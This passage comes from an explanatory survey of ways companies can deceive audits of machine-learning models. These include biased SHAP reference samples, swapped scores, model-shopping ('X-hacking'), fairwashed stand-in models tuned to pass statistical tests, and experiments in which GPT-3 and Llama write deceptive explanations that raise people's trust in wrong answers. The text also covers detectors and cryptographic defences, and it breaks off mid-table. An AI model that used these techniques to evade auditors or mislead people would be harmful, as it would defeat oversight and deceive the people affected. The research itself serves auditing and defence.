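Baniecki and Biecek (2022), in *Manipulating SHAP via Adversarial Data Perturbations*, also manipulated SHAP by altering records, in tests on medical and financial data. But altered records can expose the attacker. In *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling*, Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues found that statistical tests quickly detected this approach on two of four datasets. On a third, the approach reduced the sensitive feature's attribution by only about 15%, even after two and a half hours. Their own attack misleads by selecting which real, unaltered records to hand over.

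Their scenario gives the auditor a fair amount of information:

1. The company discloses the model's output for everybody in its dataset, along with each person's sex but none of their other details.
2. The auditor finds that men do better on average. The company replies that other differences explain this, such as muscle mass in a job that involves heavy lifting.
3. The auditor decides to use SHAP to find out how much of the gap is due to sex itself, with women as the people to be explained and men as the reference data.
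4. To protect privacy, the company supplies only a sample of full records from each group. The auditor can query the model with them.

The company picks the women at random but chooses the men carefully. It first calculates φ_j, the attribution that sex would get if man j were the only reference record. It then sets each man's chance of selection, ω_j, to make this quantity small:

(size of the sum of ω_j φ_j) + λ × (change in the distribution of outputs)

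The first part is the attribution the company wants to hide. The second part measures how much the outputs for the chosen men differ from those for all men, and λ sets the balance between the two.

Comparing women only with men stopped the bank in the linear example, but it isn't enough here, because in a neural network or a collection of trees the effect of sex can depend on a person's other features. The company selects men whose other features make sex matter little.

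The auditor checks the sample with two standard tests. One compares the sample's average output with the average for the whole group, and the other compares the full distributions. The company can run the same tests in advance, and it uses only settings that the tests detect less than 10% of the time.

Laberge and colleagues ran 46 attacks with samples of 200 records. The attacks reduced the sensitive feature's attribution by a median of about 90% for COMPAS and for a Portuguese bank's marketing data, and about 50% for Communities and Crime and for Adult Income, a census dataset. The tests consistently failed to detect the fraud. In one example from Adult Income, gender moved from the most negative attribution to sixth place.

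Hiding several related features was harder. In preliminary trials, the researchers tried to hide gender, marital status and relationship together. Two of the three attributions shrank considerably, while the third stayed about the same or grew slightly.

The auditor's main weakness is testing only outputs. An auditor who also knew the average age and income of all the men could compare those averages with the sample's. Better still, the auditor could pick outputs at random from the list and ask for the records behind them. The company might substitute another person's record with the same output, so the auditor would also need a way to confirm whose record it was.

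### Giving one person's score to another

*The Unseen Hand* (Khan and Khan, 2026) describes an attacker who alters the model's outputs before they reach the auditor. The attacker could be a firm that resells access to the model, or whoever runs the system that records its scores. They see each person's score and know their sex, but have no access to the model's workings or training data.

The attack, called targeted identity re-association, ranks people by score and then swaps the identities attached to the scores. Suppose two women score 0.9 and 0.8, two men score 0.6 and 0.4, and any score above 0.7 counts as a positive result. Both women and neither man get a positive result. If the second woman and the first man swap scores, one woman and one man get a positive result, and the list of scores stays the same. The simpler version of the attack goes through the list several times and swaps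 only neighbours, with a set probability. Another version allows swaps between people slightly further apart in the list.

Khan and Khan tested the attack on a logistic regression model that predicted diabetes in Bangladeshi patients. The share of positive predictions was 47 percentage points higher for women than for men. With a 25% chance of each exchange, five passes reduced this gap to 4 points, and after ten passes the share was 1 point higher for men. Two earlier shuffling attacks had left gaps of 29 and 15 points. The new attack also reduced the SHAP value for sex almost to zero, whereas the earlier attacks had left it detectable.

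However, hiding this unfairness exposed another kind that could be detected with equal odds, a measure that compares the model's rates of correct and false positives for the two groups. Equal odds should be close to 0, but it went from 0.03 to −0.26 after the ten passes, so an auditor who calculated it would have had a reason to investigate.

The results for German Credit are also much weaker, probably because the published procedure makes exchanges in only one direction, moving women down the ranking and men up. This narrows the gap in the diabetes data, where women had the higher scores. In the credit data, women already received slightly fewer favourable predictions, with a gap of −6 points, and five of the six settings widened it, at worst to −14. An attacker could presumably reverse the direction, but Khan and Khan report no such test. Their SHAP results cover only the diabetes data.

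A simple defence for an auditor with direct access to the model is to resubmit some of the records and check whether the scores match. If the attacker controls that access too, the auditor has to compare the reported scores with the decisions people actually received.

### Searching for a model with the right explanation

In *X-Hacking*, Sharma, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) study an analyst who keeps training models until one has the explanation they want, without tampering with anything. The name comes from p-hacking, which means trying many analyses and reporting only those that give a statistically significant result. Automated machine learning (AutoML) makes this easy because the software automatically tries many kinds of model and ways of preparing the data.

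The analyst needs a defensible model, meaning one at least as accurate as an ordinary baseline. Sharma and colleagues used a random forest with default settings as the baseline for 23 datasets. They ran the AutoML program auto-sklearn for an hour on each, and looked for more accurate models in which the baseline's most important feature had dropped out of the top three. They found none for about a third of the datasets, but for roughly another third, nearly all the more accurate models met this condition. In data on heart disease, they could also choose whether greater height appeared to raise or lower the risk.

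They then built a program that searched for models with high accuracy and a low SHAP value for a chosen feature. They ran it for up to 12 hours on each of 92 features, four from every dataset, and it found no defensible model for 20 of them. For 15 of the 23 datasets, the program could push the top feature out of the top three within an hour, and for 14 of these it needed less than six minutes. One breast cancer dataset took three seconds, while German Credit took 55 minutes.

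The search works when features share information, because a model can then rely on one instead of another without losing accuracy. In simulations, Sharma and colleagues could shift importance between two related features, but the shift shrank as they added noise that made the features less alike. If a feature shares no information with the others, a model that ignores it loses whatever accuracy that feature provided.

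The default random forest is a fairly low standard, so some of the defensible models may be noticeably worse than the best one. Sharma and colleagues also present no evidence that anyone has done this in practice.

An explanation found this way can be accurate for the selected model, so whether it misleads depends on the claim it is used to support. A scientist who concludes that being tall protects the heart is making a claim about the world and concealing equally good models that contradict it. A bank that selects a model with a low SHAP value for race, and then uses that model, has changed how it makes decisions. This may be an improvement, unless the model uses postcode as a proxy for race.

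### Do some programs make it easier?

Woźnica, Rogalska and colleagues (2026), in *Equally Good, Yet Different*, compared two AutoML programs, AutoGluon and H2O, on 28 datasets with yes-or-no outcomes. For each program they collected the models that performed nearly as well as its best one. Researchers call such a collection a Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. They then calculated

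XHack = 1 − (largest share of these models that have the same feature among their top k).

Suppose income is among the three most important features in eight of ten nearly equal models, debts in six and race in five. Income has the largest share, 0.8, so the score is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. A higher score means that the most important features differ more between models.

When Woźnica and colleagues considered only models nearly as good as the best, AutoGluon's scores were close to zero for most datasets, while H2O's were much higher and more varied. The difference remained when they included weaker models. The programs' best models performed about equally well, averaging 0.856 for AutoGluon and 0.852 for H2O on a standard measure of how well a model ranks cases. The researchers conclude that H2O's users are considerably more exposed to X-hacking.

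That conclusion needs some caution. Memory problems forced the researchers to limit H2O to 20 models, while AutoGluon had no such limit, and they calculated feature importance differently for the two programs. They acknowledge that either difference could account for part of the gap.

The score can also be falsely reassuring, because it is zero whenever all the models agree on a single feature. Woźnica and colleagues interpret zero as meaning that no manipulation is possible without losing performance. But if income were in the top three of all ten models in the example, the score would be zero, and an analyst who wanted to hide race could still choose any of the five models in which it ranked lower. To find out whether a company could hide a particular feature, an auditor would have to check that feature's rank in every model.

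### Committing in advance and reporting every good model

Preregistration, which scientists already use against p-hacking, means publishing an analysis plan before seeing the results. For explanations, the plan would have to name the explanation method, its settings, the reference data and how the model will be chosen. Sharma and colleagues think this could help if the plan is detailed enough to cover all the models and settings that an AutoML search might try. Such a plan would prevent the analyst from switching to a more convenient method or model afterwards.

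Preregistration works best when the data do not exist yet or somebody else holds them. An analyst who already has the data can search in private for a model that gives the wanted explanation, then register that model as the plan. A bank that trains models on its own customers' records nearly always has the data already, so a regulator could not rely on preregistration alone. A registered plan can still be a bad one, but registering it lets outsiders criticise a badly chosen reference group before it affects anybody.

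Analysts can instead report the whole set of good models. Woźnica and colleagues have released ARSA ML, a tool that takes the models an AutoML program has produced and shows the most important features of each one that performs nearly as well as the best. A reader could then see, for example, that race matters in only half of these models, which an explanation of a single model would conceal. However, the report leaves out models that the software never trained or did not keep, and the company decides how close to the best a model must come to be included.

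A reviewer who has the data does not need to rely on the company's search. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the reviewer run an independent AutoML search, plot how the explanation varies across the resulting models, and see where the reported explanation falls. An extreme value would be suspicious, although an honest analyst could also have arrived at it by chance.

None of this explains why the bank refused an applicant, because the refusal came from one model and the models the bank did not use don't show how that one works. Those other models may still help the applicant contest the decision, if some of them are just as accurate and would have approved the loan.

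## A company that explains its decisions with a stand-in model

A bank that keeps its decision-making model secret can show outsiders a simpler model as the explanation. This is a stand-in model, which the technical literature calls a surrogate. An honest stand-in is useful because a short list of rules that reproduces most of a bank's decisions gives applicants a reasonable idea of how the bank decides. But Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, showed that a company can pick a stand-in that hides discrimination. The term "fairwashing" now also covers audits in which a company makes a discriminatory model look fair by choosing the sample to be audited.

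### Finding a stand-in that looks fair

People usually judge a stand-in by its agreement with the real model, the share of cases in which both give the same decision. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply to a bank that favours men. The table compares two stand-ins, each of which differs from the real model on 10 of the 200 decisions.

| | Loans to men | Loans to women | Gap | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
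| Real model | 60 | 40 | 20 points | |
| Honest stand-in | 59 | 41 | 18 points | 95% |
| Fairwashed stand-in | 55 | 45 | 10 points | 95% |

The honest stand-in makes the same kinds of mistake for both sexes. It predicts a refusal for 5% of the people who got a loan and a loan for 5% of those who did not. The fairwashed stand-in predicts refusals for five men who got loans and loans for five women who were refused, which halves the gap between the sexes. When the groups are the same size, narrowing the gap by one percentage point lowers agreement with the company's actual decisions by only half a point.

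Aïvodji and colleagues wrote a program, LaundryML, that looks for such stand-ins. It answers a suing group, a set of people who complain about their decisions and demand an explanation. The stand-in is a rule list, a series of if-then rules in which the first rule that fits a person decides the case. The program works as follows:

1. Record the real model's decision for everybody in the suing group.
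2. Find the rule list that makes this sum smallest: (1 − β) × disagreement + β × unfairness + λ × number of rules.
3. Ban one of the conditions in that list and search again, until there are 50 lists to choose from.

Disagreement is the share of the group for whom the list and the real model differ. Unfairness is the gap between the two groups' rates of favourable decisions. β is the weight given to fairness, and λ sets the penalty for long lists.

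The researchers tried 12 settings on each of two datasets, with random forests as the real models. They considered only lists that were at most half as unfair as the real model, and picked the one that agreed with that model most.

| Dataset | Sensitive feature | Agreement | Unfairness, real model | Unfairness, stand-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | Sex | 90.8% | 0.13 | 0.058 |
| COMPAS | Race | 74.8% | 0.17 | 0.080 |

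They then ranked the features by importance with FairML, an auditing tool that queries a model. Sex fell from second place in the real model to last in the stand-in, and race fell from fifth to thirteenth.

The COMPAS result is not very convincing as a deception, because a quarter of the suing group could apply the rules to themselves and get a different answer from the one they received. The agreement on Adult Income also slightly overstates how well the stand-in imitates the real model. Only about a quarter of the people in those census data earn more than $50,000, so a rule that predicted a low income for everybody would agree with the real model most of the time.

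A company that answers complaints one at a time has an easier task, because each stand-in has to match only one decision. Aïvodji and colleagues built separate stand-ins for 2,634 women in the census data and 285 black defendants, measuring unfairness among the people most similar to each. When they gave fairness the most weight, the program found a stand-in for every woman that reproduced her actual decision and showed no gap between the sexes. For every defendant, it found one at most half as unfair as the real model.

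### Whether a second group would expose the stand-in

In the 2019 experiments, the rule lists agreed slightly less well with the real model on people outside the suing group, so an auditor might expose a false explanation by testing it on a second group that the company had not seen. Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, tested this idea with four datasets, four kinds of real model and three kinds of stand-in.

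They first confirmed that the attack works widely. Logistic regressions less than half as unfair as the real model still matched its predictions in more than 96% of cases for a bank's marketing data, 92% for Adult Income, 90% for credit card defaults and 81% for COMPAS. The credit card figure means little, because the real models for that data had unfairness gaps of only 1 to 4 percentage points.

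The stand-ins agreed with the company's model about as often for people outside the suing group. Agreement dropped noticeably in only a fraction of cases, so most of the false explanations would have passed the auditor's test. Many stand-ins also matched models they weren't built for. One agreed with its original neural network in 95% of cases, and with three other kinds of model in 93% to 95%. This is not surprising, because models trained on the same data tend to make similar decisions. For some combinations, no stand-in matched the new model, but a company can often update its model and keep its false explanation.

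Because agreement is a poor guide, Aïvodji and colleagues propose calculating the lowest unfairness that any stand-in can reach at a given level of agreement. The range of possible unfairness was wider for Adult Income than for COMPAS. A regulator could use this method to estimate how much unfairness a company might be able to hide, but not to tell whether it had hidden any.

### Why one customer cannot detect a false reason

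A refused applicant normally sees one decision and one explanation. Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, compare this with being turned away from a nightclub. The bouncer objects to a person's skin colour but blames their white shoes. The person can confirm that their shoes are white and that the bouncer refused them.

A company can do the same with any decision. It refuses a woman because of her sex, makes up a second model that ignores sex but also refuses her, and explains that model instead. Every yes-or-no model that ignores sex has an exact opposite that also ignores sex, and one of the two refuses her, so half of all such models will work. The company can invent a new one for each applicant, so the explanation always matches the decision, unlike LaundryML's group-wide rule lists, which sometimes don't.

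Two customers can sometimes expose a misleading explanation by comparing their cases. Suppose the bank refuses a woman who earns £30,000 and tells her it did so because she earns less than £40,000. It then lends to a man who also earns £30,000 and differs from her only in sex. If the stated reason were sufficient, the bank would have refused him too. Le Merrer and Trédan call two such cases an incoherent pair. They prove that a model that uses forbidden features always has at least one incoherent pair and that a model that ignores them has none. Finding a pair therefore proves that the model uses forbidden features, but customers may fail to find one that exists. Customers also rarely know every feature a company uses, so the bank could reply that the man and the woman differed in some other feature.

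Le Merrer and Trédan estimated how long the search might take, using 30 small neural networks trained on the German Credit data. They replaced each test applicant's forbidden features with those of other real applicants and counted how often the decision changed. If a share p of these swaps changes the decision, the chance of finding at least one incoherent pair in n tries is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Feature swapped | Swaps that changed the decision | Tries for a 99% chance | Tries for a 99.9% chance |
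|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | 1.86% | 246 | 368 |
| Sex and marital status | 0.27% | 1,704 | 2,555 |
| Age | 1.40% | 327 | 490 |
| Foreign worker | 2.27% | 201 | 301 |
| All four | 4.25% | 107 | 160 |

The last column gives the published counts. Le Merrer and Trédan present them as the number needed for 99% confidence, but their detection rates imply 99.9%, and they swap the counts for employment and age. The search is somewhat easier than they suggest, though still far beyond what one customer could do.

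It is also much quicker when the discrimination is severe. Suppose the imaginary bank's whole 20-point gap comes from sex itself and no woman would do worse as a man. A fifth of matched pairs would then get different decisions, and testing 21 pairs would give a 99% chance of finding one that did. A regulator could easily do that, but an applicant probably could not, since the bank can limit how many applications one person submits. Le Merrer and Trédan suggest that customers pool what they have seen.

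### Looking at who the stand-in gets wrong

The two stand-ins in the first table have the same agreement, but their mistakes fall on different people. Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues, in *Washing The Unwashable*, used this in 2022 to build a detector called FRAUD-Detect. The auditor needs the suing group's records, the decisions they received and the ability to query the stand-in. For each sex, the auditor then works out two rates:

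| | Real loans that the stand-in refuses | Real refusals that the stand-in turns into loans |
|---|---|---|
| Honest stand-in, men | 5% | 5% |
| Honest stand-in, women | 5% | 5% |
| Fairwashed stand-in, men | 8% | 0% |
| Fairwashed stand-in, women | 0% | 8% |

FRAUD-Detect combines the differences between the sexes into one number, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the rates are identical and grows as they move apart. The auditor treats the stand-in as fairwashed if this number exceeds a chosen threshold.

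Choosing that threshold is difficult because even an honest stand-in usually understates the discrimination. If it reproduces a share T of the real loans and turns a share F of the real refusals into loans, at the same rates for both sexes, its gap is the real gap multiplied by T − F. The honest stand-in in the example has a gap of 20 × (0.95 − 0.05), or 18 points. In practice, a stand-in's error rates will also differ somewhat between the sexes by accident, so a very strict threshold would condemn honest companies.

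In experiments on COMPAS, halving the gap of a decision tree that explained a random forest quadrupled the divergence. Shamsabadi and colleagues also considered a company that knows about the detector and looks for the fairest stand-in that will pass. For one real model with a gap of 0.214, the company could find a stand-in with no gap when the threshold was 0.2. When the threshold was 0.1, the lowest gap it could reach was 0.107. The researchers describe the detector as robust based on such results, but 0.107 is half the original gap, and Aïvodji and colleagues counted an attack as successful if it halved the gap.

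An auditor who has the decisions and knows everyone's sex can also calculate the real gap without the stand-in, so FRAUD-Detect is mainly useful for judging whether the company's explanation is honest.

### When the company supplies the evidence

FRAUD-Detect uses decisions that customers received. In many audits, the company supplies the evidence instead, and it may choose or falsify what it supplies. Lafargue, Monteiro and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness*, studied audits in which a company provides only a sample of its records. The auditor calculates the disparate impact ratio, which compares two groups' rates of favourable decisions by dividing the lower rate by the higher. American guidelines commonly treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of discrimination. The imaginary bank's ratio is 40/60, or 0.67.

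In their scenario, a supervisory authority can compare the sample with the company's full dataset using seven statistical tests, some of which cover people's other details as well as the decisions. The researchers simulated several ways of choosing or altering records and looked for the highest ratio that passed all seven tests.

| Dataset | True ratio | Best undetected, 10% sample | Best undetected, 20% sample |
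|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Employment | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Income | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Mobility | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Public health coverage | 0.32 | 0.35 | No improvement |
| Travel time | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Bank account fraud | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

The company could reach the 0.8 threshold on three of the seven datasets. Two were already close to it. In the third, on bank fraud, only about 1% of the records have a positive outcome, so a few changes to the sample change the ratio a lot. Altering people's characteristics was easy to detect, while reweighting or copying existing records was harder.

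Lafargue and colleagues recommend using larger samples, running several different tests, and not letting the company choose the sample freely. The last is probably the most important, as it is for SHAP's reference data. An authority that already has the full dataset could also calculate the ratio from that, but the result would still depend on the dataset being genuine.

A company may instead give the auditor an audit interface for querying its model, but connect a fairer model to that interface. Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, prove that an auditor with no other source cannot detect this, however many queries it makes, as long as the company's answers pass the fairness test. In a later revision, they point to discrepancies between TikTok's official data interface and its public one during the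 2024 European elections, which researchers could find only because they had two sources to compare.

Their auditor therefore checks the interface against decisions seen elsewhere, for instance by ordinary users. Matching the two sources can introduce errors. Suppose the second source gives people's names but not their sex, and guessing sex from names is right 94.2% of the time. An honest company will then seem inconsistent in 5.8% of cases. If the company falsifies a tenth of its answers, the rate rises to 0.1 × 94.2% + 0.9 × 5.8%, or 14.6%. In 127 checks, the auditor would expect about 7 inconsistencies from the honest company and 19 from the dishonest one. In an experiment on Adult Income, 127 such checks out of 750 queries gave the auditor a 70% chance of detecting manipulation. The auditor must get the error rate of the guesses from an outside source, because the company could exaggerate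 it to cover its false answers.

### A company that changes its model after the audit

An honest audit of the real model protects people only while the company goes on using that model. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, published in August 2026, calculate how much a company can discriminate afterwards if it keeps its answers the same only for the records the auditor inspected. They measure the increase in the gap between the two groups' rates of favourable decisions. Even against an auditor who picks the best records to inspect, the company can increase the gap by at least

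(N − B) / s.

B is the number of records inspected and s is the size of the larger group. N is the number of refusals in the favoured group plus approvals in the other, all of which the company could reverse to widen the gap. At the imaginary bank, 40 men were refused and 40 women were approved, so N is 80. If the auditor inspects 20 records, the bank can widen the gap by (80 − 20)/100, from 20 points to 80. To rule out any increase, the auditor would have to inspect all 80. The formula is exact when the groups are the same size, as they are here.

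A second result covers auditors who must also choose a sample whose gap is close to the model's. This requirement can make it easier for the company to change decisions without being caught, because the auditor has to use some inspections on decisions that the company had no reason to change.

These are worst cases, because the formula assumes a company that can give any answer to any record and wants to discriminate as much as possible. When Verma and colleagues limited the company to ordinary logistic regressions and neural networks, it did much less damage than the formula allows. On COMPAS, a logistic regression could hardly deviate once the auditor had inspected more than about 50 records. The researchers suggest that repeated audits and continued monitoring could reduce the risk, and a bank that expects another audit at an unknown time has less to gain from switching models.

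### Proving that the explanation comes from the real model

Cryptography can prevent a company from switching models without forcing it to disclose the one it uses. Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *ExpProof*, combine two standard techniques. A commitment is a short code computed from the model's weights. It does not reveal the weights, but the company cannot later find different weights that fit the same code. A zero-knowledge proof convinces somebody that a calculation on secret data was correct without revealing the data. For a loan, the system works like this:

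1. Before taking applications, the bank publishes a commitment to its model. The settings for LIME are also fixed in advance.
2. An applicant submits a record and a random number. The bank combines this number with a secret one it has already committed to, and uses the result to generate LIME's altered copies, so neither side can choose convenient copies.
3. The bank returns the decision, the LIME explanation and a proof that both came from the committed model.
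4. The applicant's computer checks the proof.

Proving every step of LIME would be slow, so Yadav and colleagues have the bank fit the linear model in the ordinary way and prove only that the result is very close to the best possible fit.

On a server with 64 processors, explanations from the standard versions of LIME took up to about a minute and a half to prove and 0.12 seconds to check, and the proofs took up at most 13 kilobytes. BorderLIME, a version that first looks for the nearest point where the decision changes, took nearly five minutes to prove and 0.3 seconds to check. The burden on the applicant is negligible, and a bank could probably accept a delay of a minute or two for a loan. But the tests used neural networks with only two layers of 16 units, random forests with five or six trees, and only 300 altered copies for LIME, so proofs for a commercial model could take far more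 computation.

ExpProof would stop a bank from using LaundryML or inventing a new model for each applicant, because the explanation has to come from the model that made the decision. It would also stop the bank from trying different LIME settings until it got an explanation it liked.

ExpProof would not stop a bank from committing to a model that is itself deceptive, such as Slack and colleagues' system, which detects the records LIME invents and applies a harmless rule to them. If the bank refused a woman because of her sex, its explanation would still give high repayments as the reason. The proof would be valid, because the bank used the committed model and calculated the explanation correctly, but the reason would be false. ExpProof makes the model's structure public, so people might notice a separate detector, but the bank could train a single network to behave the same way.

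Yadav and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest a further proof that the company trained the model properly. That would help only if somebody also examined the training method and the data. In the meantime, the commitment may be more useful to an auditor than the explanation. An auditor who tests the committed model with realistic matched pairs can be sure that the company will use the same model on applicants, which removes the problem that Verma and colleagues describe.

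### What EU law requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people rights over automated decisions about them. Article 22 bars decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects, unless they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person has explicitly consented. If the decision relies on a contract or consent, the company must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

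The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted that phrase on 27 February 2025 in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because she failed an automated credit assessment. The Court held that she could demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation is not enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far different data about them would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

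A bank that creates a stand-in model after each decision and explains that model has not described what it "actually applied", even if both models give the same result. However, the case did not concern stand-in models, and a court might accept an honest approximation that the bank clearly labels as one.

Under the judgment, a company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must also give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. The authority or court can therefore compare the explanation with information about the real system. But the company supplies that information, so the authority could be given false evidence, just as an auditor could.

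Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation that applies even when a decision is not fully automated. It covers decisions based on the output of most high-risk systems listed in Annex III, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then ask the organisation using the system for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it, so it matters most when a bank employee makes the final decision with the help of a score.

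An amendment to the Act has made it less clear when people can start using Article 86. The Act's general application date was 2 August 2026. The amending regulation came into force on 27 July, according to *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*, a notice from the law firm Garrigues. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary from another firm, Cuatrecasas, explains that the regulation postpones sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so the right appears to have applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the article that classifies the Annex III systems as high-risk is in the postponed part of Chapter III. A bank could therefore argue that it owes nobody an explanation under Article 86 until December 2027. Until a court settles the point, an applicant has a stronger claim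 under the GDPR, provided that the decision was fully automated.

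## Experiments on whether people are deceived

A bank can lower the SHAP value for an applicant's sex from 8 to 1 without deceiving the applicant, who may not read the explanation, may not believe it, or may contest the refusal anyway. Researchers who study explanation attacks usually measure the change in the explanation, for instance by counting how many important pixels moved or checking which feature ranked first. To learn whether the change deceives people, they have to show people the explanations and record what those people believe, trust or decide.

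### A bail model that uses race

In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) ran an early experiment of this kind with 47 law students, who all knew something about how American courts decide on bail. They first asked the students which of 37 features a model should use to predict whether a defendant would flee or reoffend. Race and gender topped the list of features to leave out, while previous jail terms and missed court dates topped the list to include.

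The researchers then built a model that the students ought to dislike. It used race and gender, ignored the two features the students most wanted, and was 83% accurate. They also built three stand-in models that agreed with it on 97% to 99% of test cases. All four were sets of if-then rules, so the researchers could show students the real model as well as the stand-ins.

Forty-one students took part in the main test. Each saw one randomly chosen set of rules and said whether they would trust the underlying model enough to deploy it. The table gives the share who said yes.

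| | Without jail terms and missed court dates | With jail terms and missed court dates |
|---|---|---|
| Race and gender shown | 9.1% (the real model) | 10% |
| Race and gender left out | 70% | 88% |

Leaving out race and gender accounted for nearly all of the difference, and the students' written reasons support this. Each group had only about ten students, so the gap between 70% and 88% amounts to one or two people, but the gap between 9.1% and 88% is much too large to be due to chance differences between the groups.

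The students were deceived because they had no way to know what the stand-in left out, not because they were careless. They objected to a model that used race whenever they could see that it did, and a stand-in that matches 98% of a model's decisions is good by the usual standard. The researchers had even warned them that the explanations showed correlations, not causes.

The remaining six students used an interactive version that let them explore several explanations of the model, including how it treated defendants of different races. Only one trusted the model. Six people are too few to establish much, and the tool gave truthful answers to their questions, which a company trying to hide something might not allow.

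*Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019) describes a smaller test, in which three people read short biographies that a network had classified as those of physicians or surgeons. Words were highlighted according to the network's attention weights. The participants judged that gender had influenced 66% of the predictions when they saw the original highlighting, and none when they saw the manipulated version. They rated the manipulated explanations almost as trustworthy as the originals. Asking people what influenced a prediction is a better test of deception than asking whether they trust a model, because the question has a right answer. However, a test with only three participants can do no more than illustrate the effect.

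### Wrong answers with supporting reasons

An attacker may also supply an explanation to get people to accept a wrong output. In *Deceptive AI Explanations*, Schneider, Meske and Vlachos (2020) tested this with film reviews that a network had labelled positive or negative. Sometimes participants saw the network's real label, and GradCAM highlighted the words that supported it. At other times the researchers reversed the label and highlighted the words that supported the reversed label. Participants rated how much they agreed that the label was correct, from 1 to 5.

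The researchers recruited 200 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. They excluded those who answered too quickly or always gave the same answer, which left 140 people and 3,500 answers. Average agreement was 3.74 for the real labels and 3.58 for the reversed ones, a statistically significant but very small difference. The network misclassified 13% of reviews in testing, so some reversed labels were right, but allowing for this would widen the gap only to about 0.22.

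This performance is surprisingly poor, since people can easily tell from a film review whether its author liked the film. The explanations may have persuaded people, or many of them may have clicked through the 25 questions without reading much. The experiment cannot distinguish these possibilities, because nobody saw a reversed label without an explanation.

In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues showed 1,192 Americans 20 statements each, either news headlines or trivia. Participants rated each statement from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw an AI system's verdict, and could then revise their rating. About half the verdicts were wrong. Some participants saw only the verdict, while others also saw a reason written by GPT-3, an early large language model. In one example, the system wrongly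 called a headline about Planned Parenthood true, citing details of a supposed bus tour.

A wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and adding a reason raised it by another 0.32. The corresponding published coefficients for true headlines, where a wrong verdict lowers belief, are −1.72 and −0.72. So the explanations had their own effect, though a smaller one than the verdicts. Each person gave 20 ratings, but the statistical model treated all the ratings as independent, which probably makes the results look more certain than they are.

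*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) separately reports the results for headlines, from 589 participants. Its title refers to the finding that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. The researchers had not registered this comparison in advance, and the limits of the rating scale may explain the result. Someone who already rates a true headline 4 out of 5 can move up only one point after an honest explanation, but can move down three after a deceptive one. If people tend to start on the correct side of the scale, deceptive explanations have more room to change their ratings.

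Reasons that did not logically support the verdict lowered belief in false headlines by 0.35 points compared with logically valid ones, but had no significant effect on belief in true headlines. People who scored well on a test of resisting the first answer that comes to mind were not significantly better protected against deception. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a headline were, if anything, slightly more likely to believe a false one after a deceptive explanation.

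GPT-3's reasons were arguments about the headlines, not accounts of how a model had reached its verdict, as a LIME explanation is meant to be. Danry and colleagues themselves use the term "pseudo-explanations". The experiment therefore supports the claim that false arguments persuade people, but it provides less evidence about people being misled about how a model works.

### The trust miscalibration gap

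Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, studied which ways of wording an explanation best preserve trust in a wrong answer. Their attacker cannot change the question or the answer, only the explanation. They measure success by the trust miscalibration gap:

gap = average trust with a wrong answer − average trust with a correct answer.

A gap near zero means people trust the AI about equally whether it is right or wrong, and a positive gap means they trust it more when it is wrong.

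The questions came from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. Llama 3.3, an openly available language model, wrote an explanation of two to five sentences for each answer. The researchers varied the wording in four ways:

- **Reasoning:** step by step, by analogy, by what would have had to be different, and so on.
- **Evidence:** citations and statistics, equations and proofs, or neither.
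- **Tone:** neutral, flattering or sympathetic.
- **Layout:** plain text, or text with features such as tables, bold type and emoji.

Other language models checked that each explanation followed its assigned wording and estimated how trustworthy it would seem. The researchers discarded the weakest, so participants saw explanations selected to be believable.

The 205 participants came from an American university and Mechanical Turk. Each saw 40 questions, with correct answers to 10 and wrong answers to 30. They rated their trust from 1 to 7 and said what they based it on.

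| Stated basis for trust | Share of wrong answers | Share of correct answers | Average trust, wrong | Average trust, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The explanation | 65.0% | 64.5% | 4.53 | 4.59 |
| Own knowledge | 19.9% | 24.6% | 4.47 | 5.76 |
| Attitude to AI | 14.4% | 10.6% | 4.03 | 3.98 |

The main finding, in the first row, is that people trusted wrong answers almost as much as correct ones when they said the explanation had determined their trust. When they relied on their own knowledge, they trusted correct answers 1.29 points more than wrong ones.

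The apparent conflict with Danry and colleagues' finding that self-declared knowledge did not help may come from a difference in what participants were asked. Danry and colleagues asked people how much they knew about a topic, which they can easily overestimate. Fan and colleagues' participants said they had relied on knowledge to answer a particular question, so many of them may actually have known the answer.

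The difficulty of the question mattered a great deal:

| Difficulty | Average trust, wrong answer | Average trust, correct answer |
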